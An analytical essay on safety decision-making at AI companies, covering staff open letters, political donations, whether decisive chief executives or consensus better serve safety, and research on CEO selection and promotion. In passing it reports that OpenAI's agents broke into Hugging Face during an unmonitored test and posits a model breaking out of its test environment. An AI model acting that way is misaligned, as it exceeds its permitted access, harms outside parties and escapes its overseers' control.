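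The cancellation saved Brockman $25 million, but the group still had plenty to spend. Leading the Future had $50 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders, and by 21 October it was spending on at least 48 congressional races, according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). In July, seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC created partly to oppose Leading the Future, according to Fearn's *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (2026). If staff complaints did stop Brockman's second payment, they kept more than a hundred times as much money from Leading the Future as those employees gave to Guardrails Alliance.

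### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of several AI companies published a short letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". thezvi stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for a slower pace now.

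The list had 1,134 signatories on the first day, according to the copy akrolsmir (2026) saved that day in *Pacing the Frontier*, and Willison later gave the number as 1,324. Of the first-day signatories, 267, or almost a quarter, were anonymous. Some may value their privacy, but others may have worried about what their employers would think.

The signatories were a small minority of staff. thezvi reproduced a count, made the same evening with staff numbers from LinkedIn, in which 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees and 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's had signed. Google's signatories equalled 1.9 per cent of Google DeepMind's staff, though some worked elsewhere in Google. Senior people were more likely to sign. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, its head of safety Saachi Jain, and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. That fits the claim that the scarcest people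 care about safety, although Anthropic's signatories also included a recruiter and a salesman.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter almost at once, but their executives had already taken similar positions. *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, by Metz and Ghaffary, notes that Anthropic had said in June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing. Sam Altman told reporters the day after publication that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording and that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). One chief executive signed the letter and another's company helped draft it, so it is better evidence that leaders and staff agreed than that staff forced executives to do anything.

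It may still have taught executives something about whether their staff would accept a delay. A chief executive considering one has to worry that ambitious researchers, like the impatient colleague in the table, will leave for a company that keeps going. After July, Altman and Amodei knew that hundreds of their own people, some very senior, would probably accept a slower pace if everyone else slowed too.

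Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks advanced AI would probably kill everyone, complained that the letter was "softpedaling". thezvi accepted that the letter was vague on purpose, but thought this was right because it let people with very different views of the danger sign. The vagueness also meant that companies could meet the letter's demand without doing much.

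### The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff

Coxon signed "Pacing the Frontier" while he was at Anthropic and resigned publicly six weeks later. "Jacob took the group chat public," one former colleague wrote to others, according to a New York Times report carried by The Irish Times. Senior people still at Anthropic then openly endorsed his warning, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, identified as the difference between his departure and earlier ones. Coxon's exit seems to have made the people who stayed more outspoken, at least for a few weeks, whereas Hirschman feared that exit would weaken voice.

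Two days after Coxon's announcement, Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee, introduced the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, which had begun as an informal side project. Its stated aims were "stronger safeguards" and helping workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments". Mishkin made Hirschman's argument when she said that people wondering whether to leave should also ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

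AI workers were also urging top executives to pause development until they had more time to work on it safely. That week, Altman offered to slow down alongside rivals and said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal until there were widely recognised safety standards. Amodei then called for a slower pace on the Saturday. The Coalition probably deserves little credit, since it had been public for only about two days by then. Coxon's resignation and the staff who backed him are more likely causes, but so is the Hugging Face attack, which had alarmed executives and researchers since July.

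The Coalition has better prospects in the case described in the last row of the table. If fifty testers would leave separately, each departure does the company little harm and it can replace them one by one, but if they would leave together, the executive has to consider losing all of them at once. For that to work, the members would have to agree in advance on what would make them leave. A launch before the company has finished the tests in its own safety framework could be one such trigger, and it fits the aim of holding companies to their commitments. But a reviewer who wants four extra weeks when no commitment requires them would need her colleagues to trust her judgement.

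### What the bargaining power can buy

Owning shares makes staff less willing to risk a delay, especially while OpenAI and Anthropic are planning to go public. An employee with $50 million in shares loses $500,000 if a delay lowers their price by 1 per cent, and one who resigns usually forfeits her unvested shares. Curi reported that elite researchers get favourable vesting schedules, so the risk of forfeiting shares probably restrains ordinary testers more than elite researchers. The effect could reverse after a public offering, because staff who can sell their shares can afford to leave.

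Researchers do not always use their bargaining power to push for caution. In November 2023, hundreds of OpenAI employees threatened to quit unless the company rehired Altman, whom the board had removed, and he was back within days (Goldman 2024, *OpenAI's week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*). Leading researchers also tend to run the projects that a reviewer might want to delay. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed "Pacing the Frontier" and whose job presumably still involves finding big gains in training, wrote that he used to wish such gains were easier to find and now rather wished they were harder.

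When a worried researcher leaves, the company may become less cautious. Jan Leike, who left OpenAI, signed the letter as an Anthropic employee. His move presumably strengthened the case for caution at Anthropic, but OpenAI lost one of the people best able to make that case. If OpenAI then replaced him with someone less worried, its executives would hear fewer objections, and the remaining staff might look more contented. Over several years, a company whose most worried researchers keep leaving could end up with a workforce that agrees with its chief executive, who would then face little pressure from resignations or objections.

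The most serious weakness in the evidence is that it concerns politics. Supporting a state bill doesn't delay a product, and the duties the bill creates usually fall on rivals too. Cancelling a donation costs the company nothing. The July letter was addressed to the government, and its signatories wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. An executive would give the same reason to a reviewer who wanted four more weeks. OpenAI did hold back a model in the autumn, but it cited its own safety standards as the reason.

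Executives can also push back. On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, which Curi took as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent. A leading researcher could be working for a rival within a week, but a reviewer whose objection that researcher might have supported would have a harder time finding another job, and would know this before writing the memo.

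## The view that decisive leaders can serve safety better than consensus

A chief executive who has the authority to launch over a reviewer's objection can also cancel a launch that the product team, the investors and most of the staff want. People who favour decisive leadership think this authority is worth protecting, and want one named person to hear the reviewer, make the decision and answer for the result. A group that needs unanimous agreement may decide too late, and afterwards nobody can tell who was responsible.

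### The case for one decision-maker

If five leaders approve a launch that turns out badly, each can say four others approved it too. Each may also have read the safety report less carefully because the others had a copy. Suppose one careful executive would spot a real danger 70 per cent of the time. Five equally careful executives, each with a veto, would miss it only about once in 400 cases, provided their mistakes are independent. But if each relies on the others and spots it only 20 per cent of the time, the five would catch it 67 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the careful executive working alone.

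Each added veto also raises the chance that a safe launch is blocked by mistake. If each of *n* people would block a safe launch with probability *e*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With five people and a 10 per cent error rate, that is 41 per cent. Eisenhardt (1989), in *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments*, quotes a vice-president at a computer firm who said consensus "essentially gave everyone veto power". The firm did everything by consensus and took 18 months over a new product.

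Waiting can also harm customers. If the new AI model resists misuse better than the one already on sale, testing it for four more weeks keeps people on the worse model for that time.

Reviewers may also object too readily. A reviewer gets the blame for a disaster she approved, but few people notice when she delays a harmless launch, so she has a reason to object when in doubt. Suppose that 5 per cent of launches are dangerous and she objects to every dangerous one. If she also objects to 90 per cent of the safe ones, a launch she objects to has only a 5.5 per cent chance of being dangerous, and an executive learns almost nothing from her objection. If she objects to just 10 per cent of the safe ones, that chance is 34 per cent. The remedy may be a more discriminating reviewer, since an executive who stops listening will miss the real dangers too.

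In an emergency there may be no time for a meeting. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work for long periods. Staff saw failures that the company's tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and better monitoring. OpenAI does not name who ordered the pause, so the episode is poor evidence for a strong chief executive in particular. The best person to stop a running system is usually whoever is watching it. A company can let any engineer on duty stop the system and leave the decision to restart it to the chief executive.

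### Learning from release

Executives who launch over an objection can give a safety reason. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to expect artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks) to arrive as a sudden jump. If it did, today's weaker systems would be useful mainly as practice, and a company should handle them more cautiously than their abilities seem to warrant.

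OpenAI now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, and it concludes that the way to make the next one safe is to release the current one, watch how people use and misuse it, and correct what goes wrong. Some experience supports this. About two years after opening its models to outside developers in June 2020, OpenAI reported that misuse often differed from what it had feared most. A reviewer working only in a laboratory might therefore have spent four weeks testing for the wrong thing.

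OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 in February 2019. Because it feared malicious use, the company released only a partial version at first and the full version months later. It now cites this example of its older approach as a case of "outsized caution".

*OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) covers a public objection that Miles Brundage made in March 2025. Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the discussions about the GPT-2 release. He praised most of the post but said that the release had itself been gradual, that OpenAI had shared what it learned at each stage, and that many security experts had thanked it for its caution. He wrote that none of this had depended on expecting a sudden jump.

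Brundage seems to be right that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi quotes a version of OpenAI's post with the wording "didn't release", but the version on the company's site has "initially didn't release", which is closer to what happened. It is harder to judge whether the caution was excessive. Many academics thought so at the time, and GPT-2 looks weak now. But if each launch has a 2 per cent chance of causing harm, about 98 out of 100 delays will look unnecessary afterwards, even if the risk justified them.

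Brundage was more worried about the burden of proof. He thought the post implied that a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts on a concern, and should otherwise "just keep shipping". The reviewer's 2 per cent chance of harm was enough to make delay better for everyone collectively, but it was not overwhelming evidence, so a leader who insisted on such evidence would wrongly override her.

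Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that gradual release works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's systems would fit this pattern. The harm also has to be small enough to recover from, as when a chatbot gives bad advice and the company withdraws it. A company cannot withdraw instructions for a weapon once someone has copied them.

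OpenAI presents its internal pause as support for gradual release, and the episode does show that use can reveal problems that tests miss. But the access was limited and monitored, much as a cautious reviewer would have proposed. OpenAI also learned from an incident that harmed another company. Within days of publishing its account of the pause, it disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face during a test that nobody was monitoring.

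### When a leader should decide alone

Victor Vroom and Philip Yetton tried to work out when a manager should decide alone, consult staff or share the decision. Their book *Leadership and Decision-Making* (1973) describes five procedures, which Mind Tools labels as follows:

- A1: the manager decides with the information already to hand.
- A2: the manager asks staff for specific facts, then decides.
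- C1: the manager explains the problem to people individually and hears their opinions, then decides.
- C2: the manager does the same in a meeting, then decides.
- G2: the group looks for a solution it can agree on, and the manager accepts it.

C1 and C2 are forms of advisory review. G2 gives staff a share of the decision itself.

The manager answers a set of yes-or-no questions and uses the answers to rule out any procedure that would endanger the quality of the decision or the staff's acceptance of it. A manager who is short of time then takes the quickest procedure left. The table applies the questions to two cases: the chief executive deciding whether to launch on Monday, and an engineer who sees a model breaking out of its test environment.

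| Question | Launch on Monday | Model breaking out |
|---|---|---|
| Does the quality of the decision matter? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the person deciding have enough information? | No, the testers have it; rules out A1 | Yes, the engineer can see what is happening |
| Is it clear what is missing and where to find it? | No; rules out A2 and C1 | Nothing essential is missing |
| Must staff accept the decision for it to work? | Perhaps, if they will run the safeguards | No, one person can cut off access |
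| Do staff share the organisation's goals? | Disputed; if not, rules out G2 | Makes no difference here |
| How much time is there? | Days | Minutes |
| Procedure | Usually C2 | A1 |

For the launch, Vroom and Yetton would normally have the chief executive call a meeting, hear everybody and then decide alone. They would prescribe G2, in which the group decides by consensus, only if staff had to accept the decision, would not accept one imposed on them, and shared the company's goals. In the original rules, time matters only in choosing among the procedures that the other rules allow, so a launch date is never a reason to decide without the testers.

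Vroom and Yetton's question about goals fits safety decisions poorly because it refers to the organisation's goals. If a reviewer cares more about outsiders than the company does, that difference would count as a reason to keep the decision away from staff. The rules are meant to help a manager reach a decision that is good for the organisation, and they offer little help when the public needs a different one.

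The rules have some experimental support. *Participation Under Conditions of Conflict* (Ettling and Jago, 1988) reports that earlier research had backed all of them except the one for conflict. That rule calls for bringing people together when they are likely to disagree and their acceptance is critical, conditions that could easily apply to a disputed launch.

Yes-or-no answers are also a blunt way to describe how much a chief executive knows. Decision Making for Leaders, a website about the method, calls the original rules "crude devices". The later version, in Vroom's *Educating managers for decision making and leadership* (2003), has 11 situational factors that affect how well participation works and how long it takes. Treating these factors as matters of degree lets a manager weigh a slightly better decision against the time it would take.

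### Fast decisions at eight computer firms

Eisenhardt wanted to know how executives make major decisions quickly when information is often wrong or out of date. In 1984 and 1985 she and her colleagues studied eight microcomputer firms with 50 to 500 employees. They interviewed all 53 members of the firms' top management teams, usually for 90 minutes to two hours. They used these interviews, questionnaires and company documents to reconstruct ten decisions, such as whether to develop a new product or form an alliance. They timed each decision from the first deliberate step, such as scheduling a meeting, to the commitment to act.

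Four firms took six weeks to four months to make each decision, and the other four took six to eighteen months. The fast teams used more information than the slow ones, but most of it was about the present. They watched bookings, cash and engineering milestones, and held an average of 2.5 operations meetings a week. Omicron, one of the slow firms (all the names are pseudonyms), spent about six months forecasting technical trends.

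The fast teams also compared several options at once. Zap negotiated with more than one possible partner while preparing to sell shares to the public and arranging bank credit. When its first-choice partner dropped out, it quickly made a deal with the second. The whole decision took three months.

Chief executives of fast firms consulted the whole team but relied most on one or two experienced advisers, whom Eisenhardt calls counselors. Triumph's new chief executive found nobody suitable on his team, so he brought in a 55-year-old consultant he had known for about 15 years. When people disagreed, the fast firms used what one executive called "consensus with qualification". The team tried to agree, and if it could not, the chief executive chose, often with the vice-president responsible for that area. Executives liked this method because most wanted a say without having to decide matters outside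 their own field.

Eisenhardt found no pattern linking decision speed to how much power the chief executive had or how much the team disagreed. At one company, Alpha, the autocratic chief executive worked alone on one product for most of a year, and then his team rejected it. With the annual meeting approaching, he picked another product without consulting anyone. "I said 'to hell with it' and shoved it down their throats," he recalled.

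Waiting for consensus did not work well either. At Presidential and in one of Omicron's two decisions, executives settled the matter only after leading opponents had left the firm. In a dispute over safety, that would mean losing the people who had seen the danger.

The fast firms generally did better afterwards. Forefront's sales tripled, while Neutron, one of the slow firms, went bankrupt. Eisenhardt calls this evidence "tenuous" because so much else affects performance, and she warns that snap decisions by an impulsive chief executive might lead to fatal errors. She measured performance mainly by sales, profits and executives' own ratings, so a fast firm could have done well on all of these while harming people outside it.

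Eight firms are enough to disprove the claim that consulting people always makes executives slow, since one counterexample would do, but too few to show how strongly advice and speed are correlated in general. Eisenhardt also checked her conclusions against the same firms she drew them from. If four of the eight firms share some trait, there is a 1 in 35 chance that it perfectly separates the fast firms from the slow ones by luck. A researcher who looked at 50 such unrelated traits would have a 77 per cent chance of finding at least one that separated them perfectly.

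Luck is a less likely explanation where the interviews show how a practice saved time, as they do for Zap's spare options. The finding that power made no difference to speed is weaker, because a study of eight firms could easily miss a moderate effect.

Concentrated power may do harm by affecting what the leader hears. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, found that subordinates of powerful chief executives formed alliances and plotted, while the chief executives withheld information. This behavior was associated with poor performance. A vice-president at one firm, Alpha, listed the boss's rules as commandments, among them "Thou shalt not explore new markets without presidential approval." A safety reviewer at such a company might well keep her doubts to herself. Six of the eight firms appear in both studies, however, so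 neither study independently confirms the other.

### Speed, decisiveness and refusing to listen

Speed, decisiveness and refusing to listen are separate traits, though arguments about strong leaders often treat them as one. Speed is how soon an executive decides after someone raises an issue. Decisiveness is a willingness to settle a disagreement that would otherwise continue. An executive refuses to listen if no objection could have changed the decision. Zap's executives were quick and decisive, and they listened. Presidential's executives debated for a year and a half and settled very little. Alpha's chief executive listened to almost nobody and was still slow.

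Deciding fast is also different from launching fast. Eisenhardt opens with Gavilan Computer, which raised $31 million from venture capitalists and filed for bankruptcy protection in 1984, after losing its technical lead through delays and indecision. An AI executive who fears the same fate should want prompt decisions, but a decision to delay a launch can be prompt. If he reads the reviewer's memo on Thursday and that afternoon postpones Monday's launch by four weeks, he has decided quickly.

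He may have listened even if he launches on Monday. One way to find out is to ask him, before the results come in, what would make him wait. In the earlier example, a 6 per cent chance of harm would have made delay worthwhile even for the company. The tests might change his mind if he can name a figure like that, but otherwise the review is a formality.

### Making the two compatible

Advisory review and decisive leadership are compatible in principle, since both C2 and consensus with qualification let one person decide after hearing the others. In practice, the chief executive has to hear the objection before promising anyone a launch date, preferably from the person who ran the tests. OpenAI's framework lets its leadership decide without the Safety Advisory Group, which makes sense in an emergency, but an ordinary launch leaves time to consult the group first.

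The adviser should also have little to lose by being frank. Many of the counselors in the fast firms had plateaued in their careers, and Eisenhardt thought that advisers with nothing left to prove were likely to be especially trustworthy. "I'm not in it for the money," one said. A head of safety who hopes for promotion is in a weaker position. Several counselors were also old colleagues of the chief executive, which can make it easier to speak openly but harder to insist.

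A leader's accountability means little unless somebody can impose consequences on him. Before a launch, he could write down the safety objection and his reasons for rejecting it, and send both to a board that can remove him. If harm followed, he could not say that nobody had warned him. The reviewer who raised the objection would also have to be specific, because the board could later compare her warning with what happened.

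How much discretion an executive should have depends on whether they can undo a mistake. They can still launch a model after a four-week delay, but they may be unable to take it back once it is launched. It is therefore reasonable to let an executive decide on a limited release that they can withdraw, but much less reasonable to let them decide whether to publish a model for anyone to copy.

Even a leader who meets all these conditions may not care enough about people outside the company. He could hear the reviewer out, decide promptly, record his reasons and still launch on Monday. Whether he cares enough about outsiders' losses to delay the launch depends partly on what kind of person companies promote to the top.

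## Do promotion and succession select leaders who consult less?

A chief executive may rarely listen to reviewers for several reasons. The board may have chosen him because he seemed decisive, or he may have won earlier promotions by taking risks that happened to turn out well. He may also have listened well until he got the job, and then found that he no longer had to. The remedy depends on the cause. A board can change what it looks for in a candidate, and a company can change how it judges its managers. But if power itself makes people stop listening, the next chief executive will need the same restraints.

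### What boards look for

Much of the evidence about candidates for chief executive comes from ghSMART, a consulting firm that investors and boards pay to interview them. *Which CEO Characteristics and Abilities Matter?* (Kaplan, Klebanov and Sorensen, 2012) used ghSMART's reports on 316 candidates, written for private equity investors between 2000 and 2006. Some of the deals were buyouts, in which investors usually take control of an established company, and the rest were venture capital investments in younger companies. Each interviewer spent four hours going through the candidate's life in stages, starting in childhood, and then graded the candidate on 30 characteristics.

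The grades tended to rise and fall together, which Kaplan and colleagues interpret as general ability. The next biggest difference was between candidates with strong interpersonal skills, such as listening, teamwork and openness to criticism, and candidates who were better at execution, meaning they were fast, aggressive, persistent and quick to act without instructions. But when Kaplan and colleagues scored the two sets of skills separately, the correlation between them was slightly positive, at 0.1, so a board that wants someone who gets things done does not have to accept a bad listener.

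The grade for aggressiveness comes closest to the behaviour that worries a safety reviewer. A candidate scores low if he "takes a wait-and-see attitude, moving more slowly to minimize risk", which describes a chief executive who grants the reviewer her four weeks. (The grade records how far a candidate has the trait, whether or not it is a good one to have.)

Kaplan and colleagues then asked the investors how the 224 people who got or kept the job had done. The investors assessed 81 of them and said 46 per cent of those had succeeded. The researchers judged more of the 224 from public records, such as sales and bankruptcies. In buyouts, a chief executive who scored one standard deviation higher on execution was 13 to 36 percentage points more likely to succeed, depending on how success was measured and which other factors were included. Interpersonal skill made no clear difference in buyouts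 and was associated with somewhat worse results in venture capital companies.

The table shows how the chance of being judged a success by the investors changed with each step up in grade, such as from A− to A. "Unclear" marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Characteristic | Buyouts (percentage points) | Venture capital (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
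| Persistence | +51 | +2, unclear |
| Acting without instructions | +43 | +14 |
| Keeping commitments | +38 | −5, unclear |
| Aggressiveness | +16, unclear | +10, unclear |
| Speed | +13, unclear | +8, unclear |
| Openness to criticism | +5, unclear | −7, unclear |
| Listening | −3, unclear | −7, unclear |
| Teamwork | −21, unclear | −14 |

The buyout investors did best with people who finished things and kept their promises. Speed and aggressiveness may also have helped, but the evidence is weaker, and listening made little difference. These figures cover only 32 buyout chief executives and fewer than 50 in venture capital companies, so the study could easily have missed a real effect of listening. With 30 characteristics tested, one or two would also look important by chance.

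Success here means success for investors. None of the 30 grades covers concern for people outside the company. Integrity comes closest, but the candidates averaged 3.6 out of 4 for it, so it hardly distinguished them. ghSMART gives a high grade for commitments to a candidate who "gets the job done, no matter what". He can earn that grade by overriding the reviewer to keep a promise to investors to launch on Monday, or by waiting to keep a promise to the public that the company will finish its safety tests first.

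In theory, a board also has a reason to want a leader who is slow to change his mind. Kaplan and colleagues cite a model by Bolton, Brunnermeier and Veldkamp in which employees have to coordinate around the direction their leader chooses. A leader who adjusts to every new piece of information is hard to follow, while one who overrates his first judgement is easier to follow. The benefit is greatest in companies where many people have to coordinate. But such a leader also ignores information he ought to act on, which may include a reviewer's report.

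### Getting on the shortlist and getting the job

*Are CEOs Different?* (Kaplan and Sorensen, 2021) extended the work to about 2,600 candidates for several kinds of senior post. Candidates for chief financial officer were more interpersonal, analytical and attentive to detail than candidates for chief executive, who leaned towards execution. Among candidates for other jobs, those who resembled the chief executive candidates were more likely to become chief executives later. Someone with the careful, analytical temperament of a good safety reviewer therefore probably starts at a disadvantage.

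Among the candidates a company considers, the preference seems to reverse. Companies were more likely to hire candidates with better interpersonal skills, and an early draft of Kaplan and Sorensen (2016) reported the same pattern for each type of post. Because the 2012 study linked success to execution, they suggest that boards give interpersonal skills too much weight. That criticism is fair for a board that cares only about returns. But if listening to a reviewer prevents harm to outsiders, the investors' verdicts would not reflect that benefit, and a board that picked the better listener may have chosen well.

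The preference for interpersonal candidates may also be weaker than it first appeared. *Have CEOs Changed?* (Decressin, Kaplan and Sorensen, 2024) analysed 4,939 assessments from 2000 to 2019, including those of 1,299 candidates for chief executive. The candidates who got the job were again more interpersonal than those who did not, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the candidate's sex, who owned the company, and whether the candidate already held the post. The preference did remain after the same adjustments among the 3,039 candidates for jobs other than chief executive or finance chief, such as vice-president and director, and many future chief executives come from these jobs.

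These interviews give no evidence that boards chose worse listeners over the two decades. Candidates for chief executive became slightly more execution-oriented, but the people companies hired stayed about the same, and their average grade for openness to criticism rose.

Most companies also told ghSMART what they wanted the new executive to achieve. Decressin and colleagues sorted these aims into eight topics: staffing, growth, strategy, operations, relations with investors and the board, acquisitions, costs, and selling the company or taking it public. Preventing harm to the public is not among them. The aims had some influence on whom companies chose, since those that put staffing near the top tended to hire more interpersonal chief executives. An AI company that put safety near the top might also choose a different kind of person, but nobody seems to have tested this.

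All these studies depend on one firm's interviews, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. In the 2012 sample, 85 per cent of companies had ghSMART assess only one candidate, so the comparisons are mostly between candidates for jobs at different companies. They are weak evidence of how a board chooses between rivals for the same job.

### Two consultancies, two answers

ghSMART's own consultants have made far bolder claims for decisiveness. Botelho, Powell, Kincaid and colleagues (2017), in *What Sets Successful CEOs Apart*, presented the results of the firm's CEO Genome project, which drew on thousands of its assessments. They reported that people described as decisive were 12 times more likely to be high-performing chief executives. Among chief executives who lost their jobs over their decision-making, only a third had made bad decisions, and the others had been indecisive.

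These consultants sell assessments of executives, so they benefit commercially from a short list of winning behaviours. Academic studies that use the firm's interviews found no effect as large. Hindsight can also distort ratings of decisiveness, because people tend to call a boss decisive when things have gone well, and rash or hesitant when they have gone badly. The same article reported that highly confident candidates were more than twice as likely to get the job but did no better in it, a less comfortable finding for the boards that are ghSMART's customers.

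*The Seasoned Executive's Decision-Making Style* (Brousseau, Driver, Hourihan and colleagues, 2006) came close to the opposite conclusion, using a database of more than 120,000 people held by the recruitment firm Korn/Ferry. Successful junior managers tended to give quick, firm orders, while successful senior managers were more open and participative. The commanding style that suits a first-line supervisor became a handicap higher up. Korn/Ferry sells assessments too, so there is a commercial interest behind both conclusions. The study also compared different people at different levels, so it cannot show whether managers changed as they rose or whether the participative ones rose further.

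Some of the conflict comes from differences in measurement. Brousseau and colleagues used managers' reports of their own style, while ghSMART's interviewers judged past behaviour. The two studies also made different comparisons. A chief executive may consult more than she did as a junior manager, because she is now responsible for many things she does not understand, and still consult less than her finance chief.

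A chief executive who spends a lot of time in meetings may still not be open to advice. *CEO Behavior and Firm Performance*, by Bandiera, Hansen and colleagues, analysed the diaries of 1,114 chief executives in six countries. Some concentrated on high-level meetings that brought several functions together, while others mostly met people from core functions one at a time. Companies led by the first group were more productive on average, and the difference appeared only after the chief executive had arrived. That is encouraging for anyone who wants the safety team included in meetings with the product and finance teams, but diaries cannot show whether anyone at a meeting changed the chief executive's mind.

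### Promotion as a contest

Even a board that prefers careful people may promote bold ones if it judges them by results. Suppose ten managers are competing for one promotion, each runs a single project, and the best result wins. Seven are cautious, and each of their projects returns 1. Three are bold, and each of theirs returns 3 or −2 with equal odds, an average of only 0.5. A bold manager wins unless all three fail, so the chance of a bold winner is

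1 − 0.5³ = 87.5 per cent,

although bold managers make up 30 per cent of the field and are worth half as much to the company. Each bold manager has a 29 per cent chance of the promotion. Each cautious one has less than 2 per cent.

Some obvious remedies do little. Dismissing everyone whose project loses money doesn't change who wins, because the winner's project made money. Looking at a longer record helps, but slowly. If the board adds up each manager's results over 12 independent projects, a bold manager still wins 48 per cent of the time. If ten winners of such contests then compete for the next job up on the same terms, the chance that a bold manager gets it rises to more than 99 per cent.

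The cautious managers may also notice who gets promoted. If all seven start to gamble, everyone has an equal chance of promotion again, but the expected total return from the company's ten projects is 5, compared with 10 if all ten managers were cautious.

Anand Goel and Anjan Thakor develop the argument more fully in *Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (2008). In their model, the board has to infer a manager's ability from results. Overconfident managers overrate the accuracy of what they know, so they take larger risks than they realise, and one of them is more likely to produce the best result. The board then promotes an overconfident manager even though it is trying to do its best for shareholders. Shareholders may benefit up to a point, because a little overconfidence offsets the caution of a manager who dislikes risk. Too much overconfidence destroys value, and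 the board in the model dismisses chief executives who have far too much or far too little confidence.

Goel and Thakor also conclude that overconfident chief executives spend too little on acquiring information, which links winning promotion contests to ignoring reviewers. A person who thinks he already knows the odds sees little point in four more weeks of tests. A manager who gambles knowingly, by contrast, may badly want a good estimate of the odds before he bets. The mathematics shows that sensible boards could promote overconfident people, but not how often they do. Real promotions also depend on reputation, friendships and who is available.

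Results are an even poorer guide when safety is at risk, because the harm is rare. Suppose one manager always launches on time, and another gives the reviewer the four weeks she asks for before each launch. Each on-time launch has a 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm. After ten launches, there is an 82 per cent chance that the first manager has caused none. In that case, anyone comparing their records would see only that the second manager took 40 weeks longer.

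A board can avoid this by judging the decision as well as the result. In the contest above, a board that knew the bold projects were worth only 0.5 on average would promote a cautious manager every time. To judge a launch decision, the board would need to know what the reviewer had asked for and why the manager refused.

### What power does to listening

A leader chosen because she listens well may listen less once she has power. *The Detrimental Effects of Power on Confidence, Advice Taking, and Accuracy* (2011), by See, Morrison, Rothman and colleagues, reports four studies of how power affects advice taking. In the first, working professionals rated their own power and confidence, and their coworkers rated how readily they took advice. In another, people reported how powerful they were and completed an advice-taking task. The other two were experiments in which the researchers manipulated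 participants' power. In all four, more powerful people took less advice, and greater confidence in their own judgement seemed to explain it. In the final experiment they also gave less accurate answers, so they were not just rejecting bad advice.

A common way to measure advice-taking is to ask how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the adviser's:

*w* = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

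A value of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it completely. In the earlier example, delaying a launch was better for the company itself once the chance of harm passed 5 per cent. Suppose the chief executive puts that chance at 1 per cent and the reviewer puts it at 10 per cent. With a value of 0.5, he raises his estimate to 5.5 per cent and delays. With a value of 0.3, he raises it to only 3.7 per cent and launches. In both cases he has listened to her and would probably call himself open-minded.

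The survey cannot show whether power made people confident or confidence helped them gain power. The experiments address that problem, but power in a laboratory is brief, and nobody there has to answer to a board if a launch goes wrong. That accountability could make a real chief executive listen more carefully. Years of deference from others could also have a much larger effect than a short experiment can produce.

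Power also affects the advice leaders receive. In *Set Up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) surveyed chief executives and the managers and directors who worked with them. Chief executives who received more flattery and agreement had a higher opinion of their own strategic judgement and were less likely to change strategy when the company performed badly. A reviewer who softens her objection out of politeness may unintentionally contribute to this.

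These findings suggest how senior managers could come to ask more people for advice while being swayed less by each. A head of safety might attend every important meeting and still lose most of the arguments. To detect this, the chief executive could write down his estimate before seeing hers. After a dozen decisions, the board could calculate *w* to see whether her advice was making any difference.

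### The first months in the job

A new chief executive may feel pressure to prove himself quickly, and a request for delay is awkward when he has just promised a fresh start. If Botelho and colleagues are right that boards dismiss more people for indecision than for bad decisions, he has good reason to look decisive.

Research on successions gives this idea only partial support. John Gabarro studied more than a dozen successions for *When a New Manager Takes Charge* (1985) and found that new managers made a first wave of changes within months and the largest wave later, after a quieter period spent learning how the organisation worked. Even the managers who seemed most active at the start had therefore not yet made their biggest decisions, which leaves time for a reviewer to be heard.

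Early action can also mean doing less. *CEO Investment Cycles* (Pan, Wang and Weisbach, 2016) found that companies invest less in a chief executive's first three years than later in his tenure, by about 6 to 8 percentage points a year, and are more likely to get rid of existing assets. A new leader at an AI company might equally cancel a dangerous project that his predecessor loved or close an expensive safety team. Neither study measured whether new leaders took advice, so the idea that they override more objections remains a guess.

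### Founders, their managers and their successors

Most of this research is about people who were appointed to their positions. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk helped found the companies they run, so they were not promoted into the top job. Google is the main exception among the large developers, having promoted Sundar Pichai from inside the company in 2015. At the others, promotion and succession mainly determine who manages below the founders and who eventually replaces them. The effects of holding power don't depend on having been promoted, so they could apply fully to founders.

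The evidence on managers is mixed. The ghSMART interviews suggest that companies prefer people with good interpersonal skills for jobs below chief executive. But the problem with promotion contests is probably worse at an AI developer than at an ordinary company, because everyone sees a successful model within days but never sees the accident that a cautious manager prevented.

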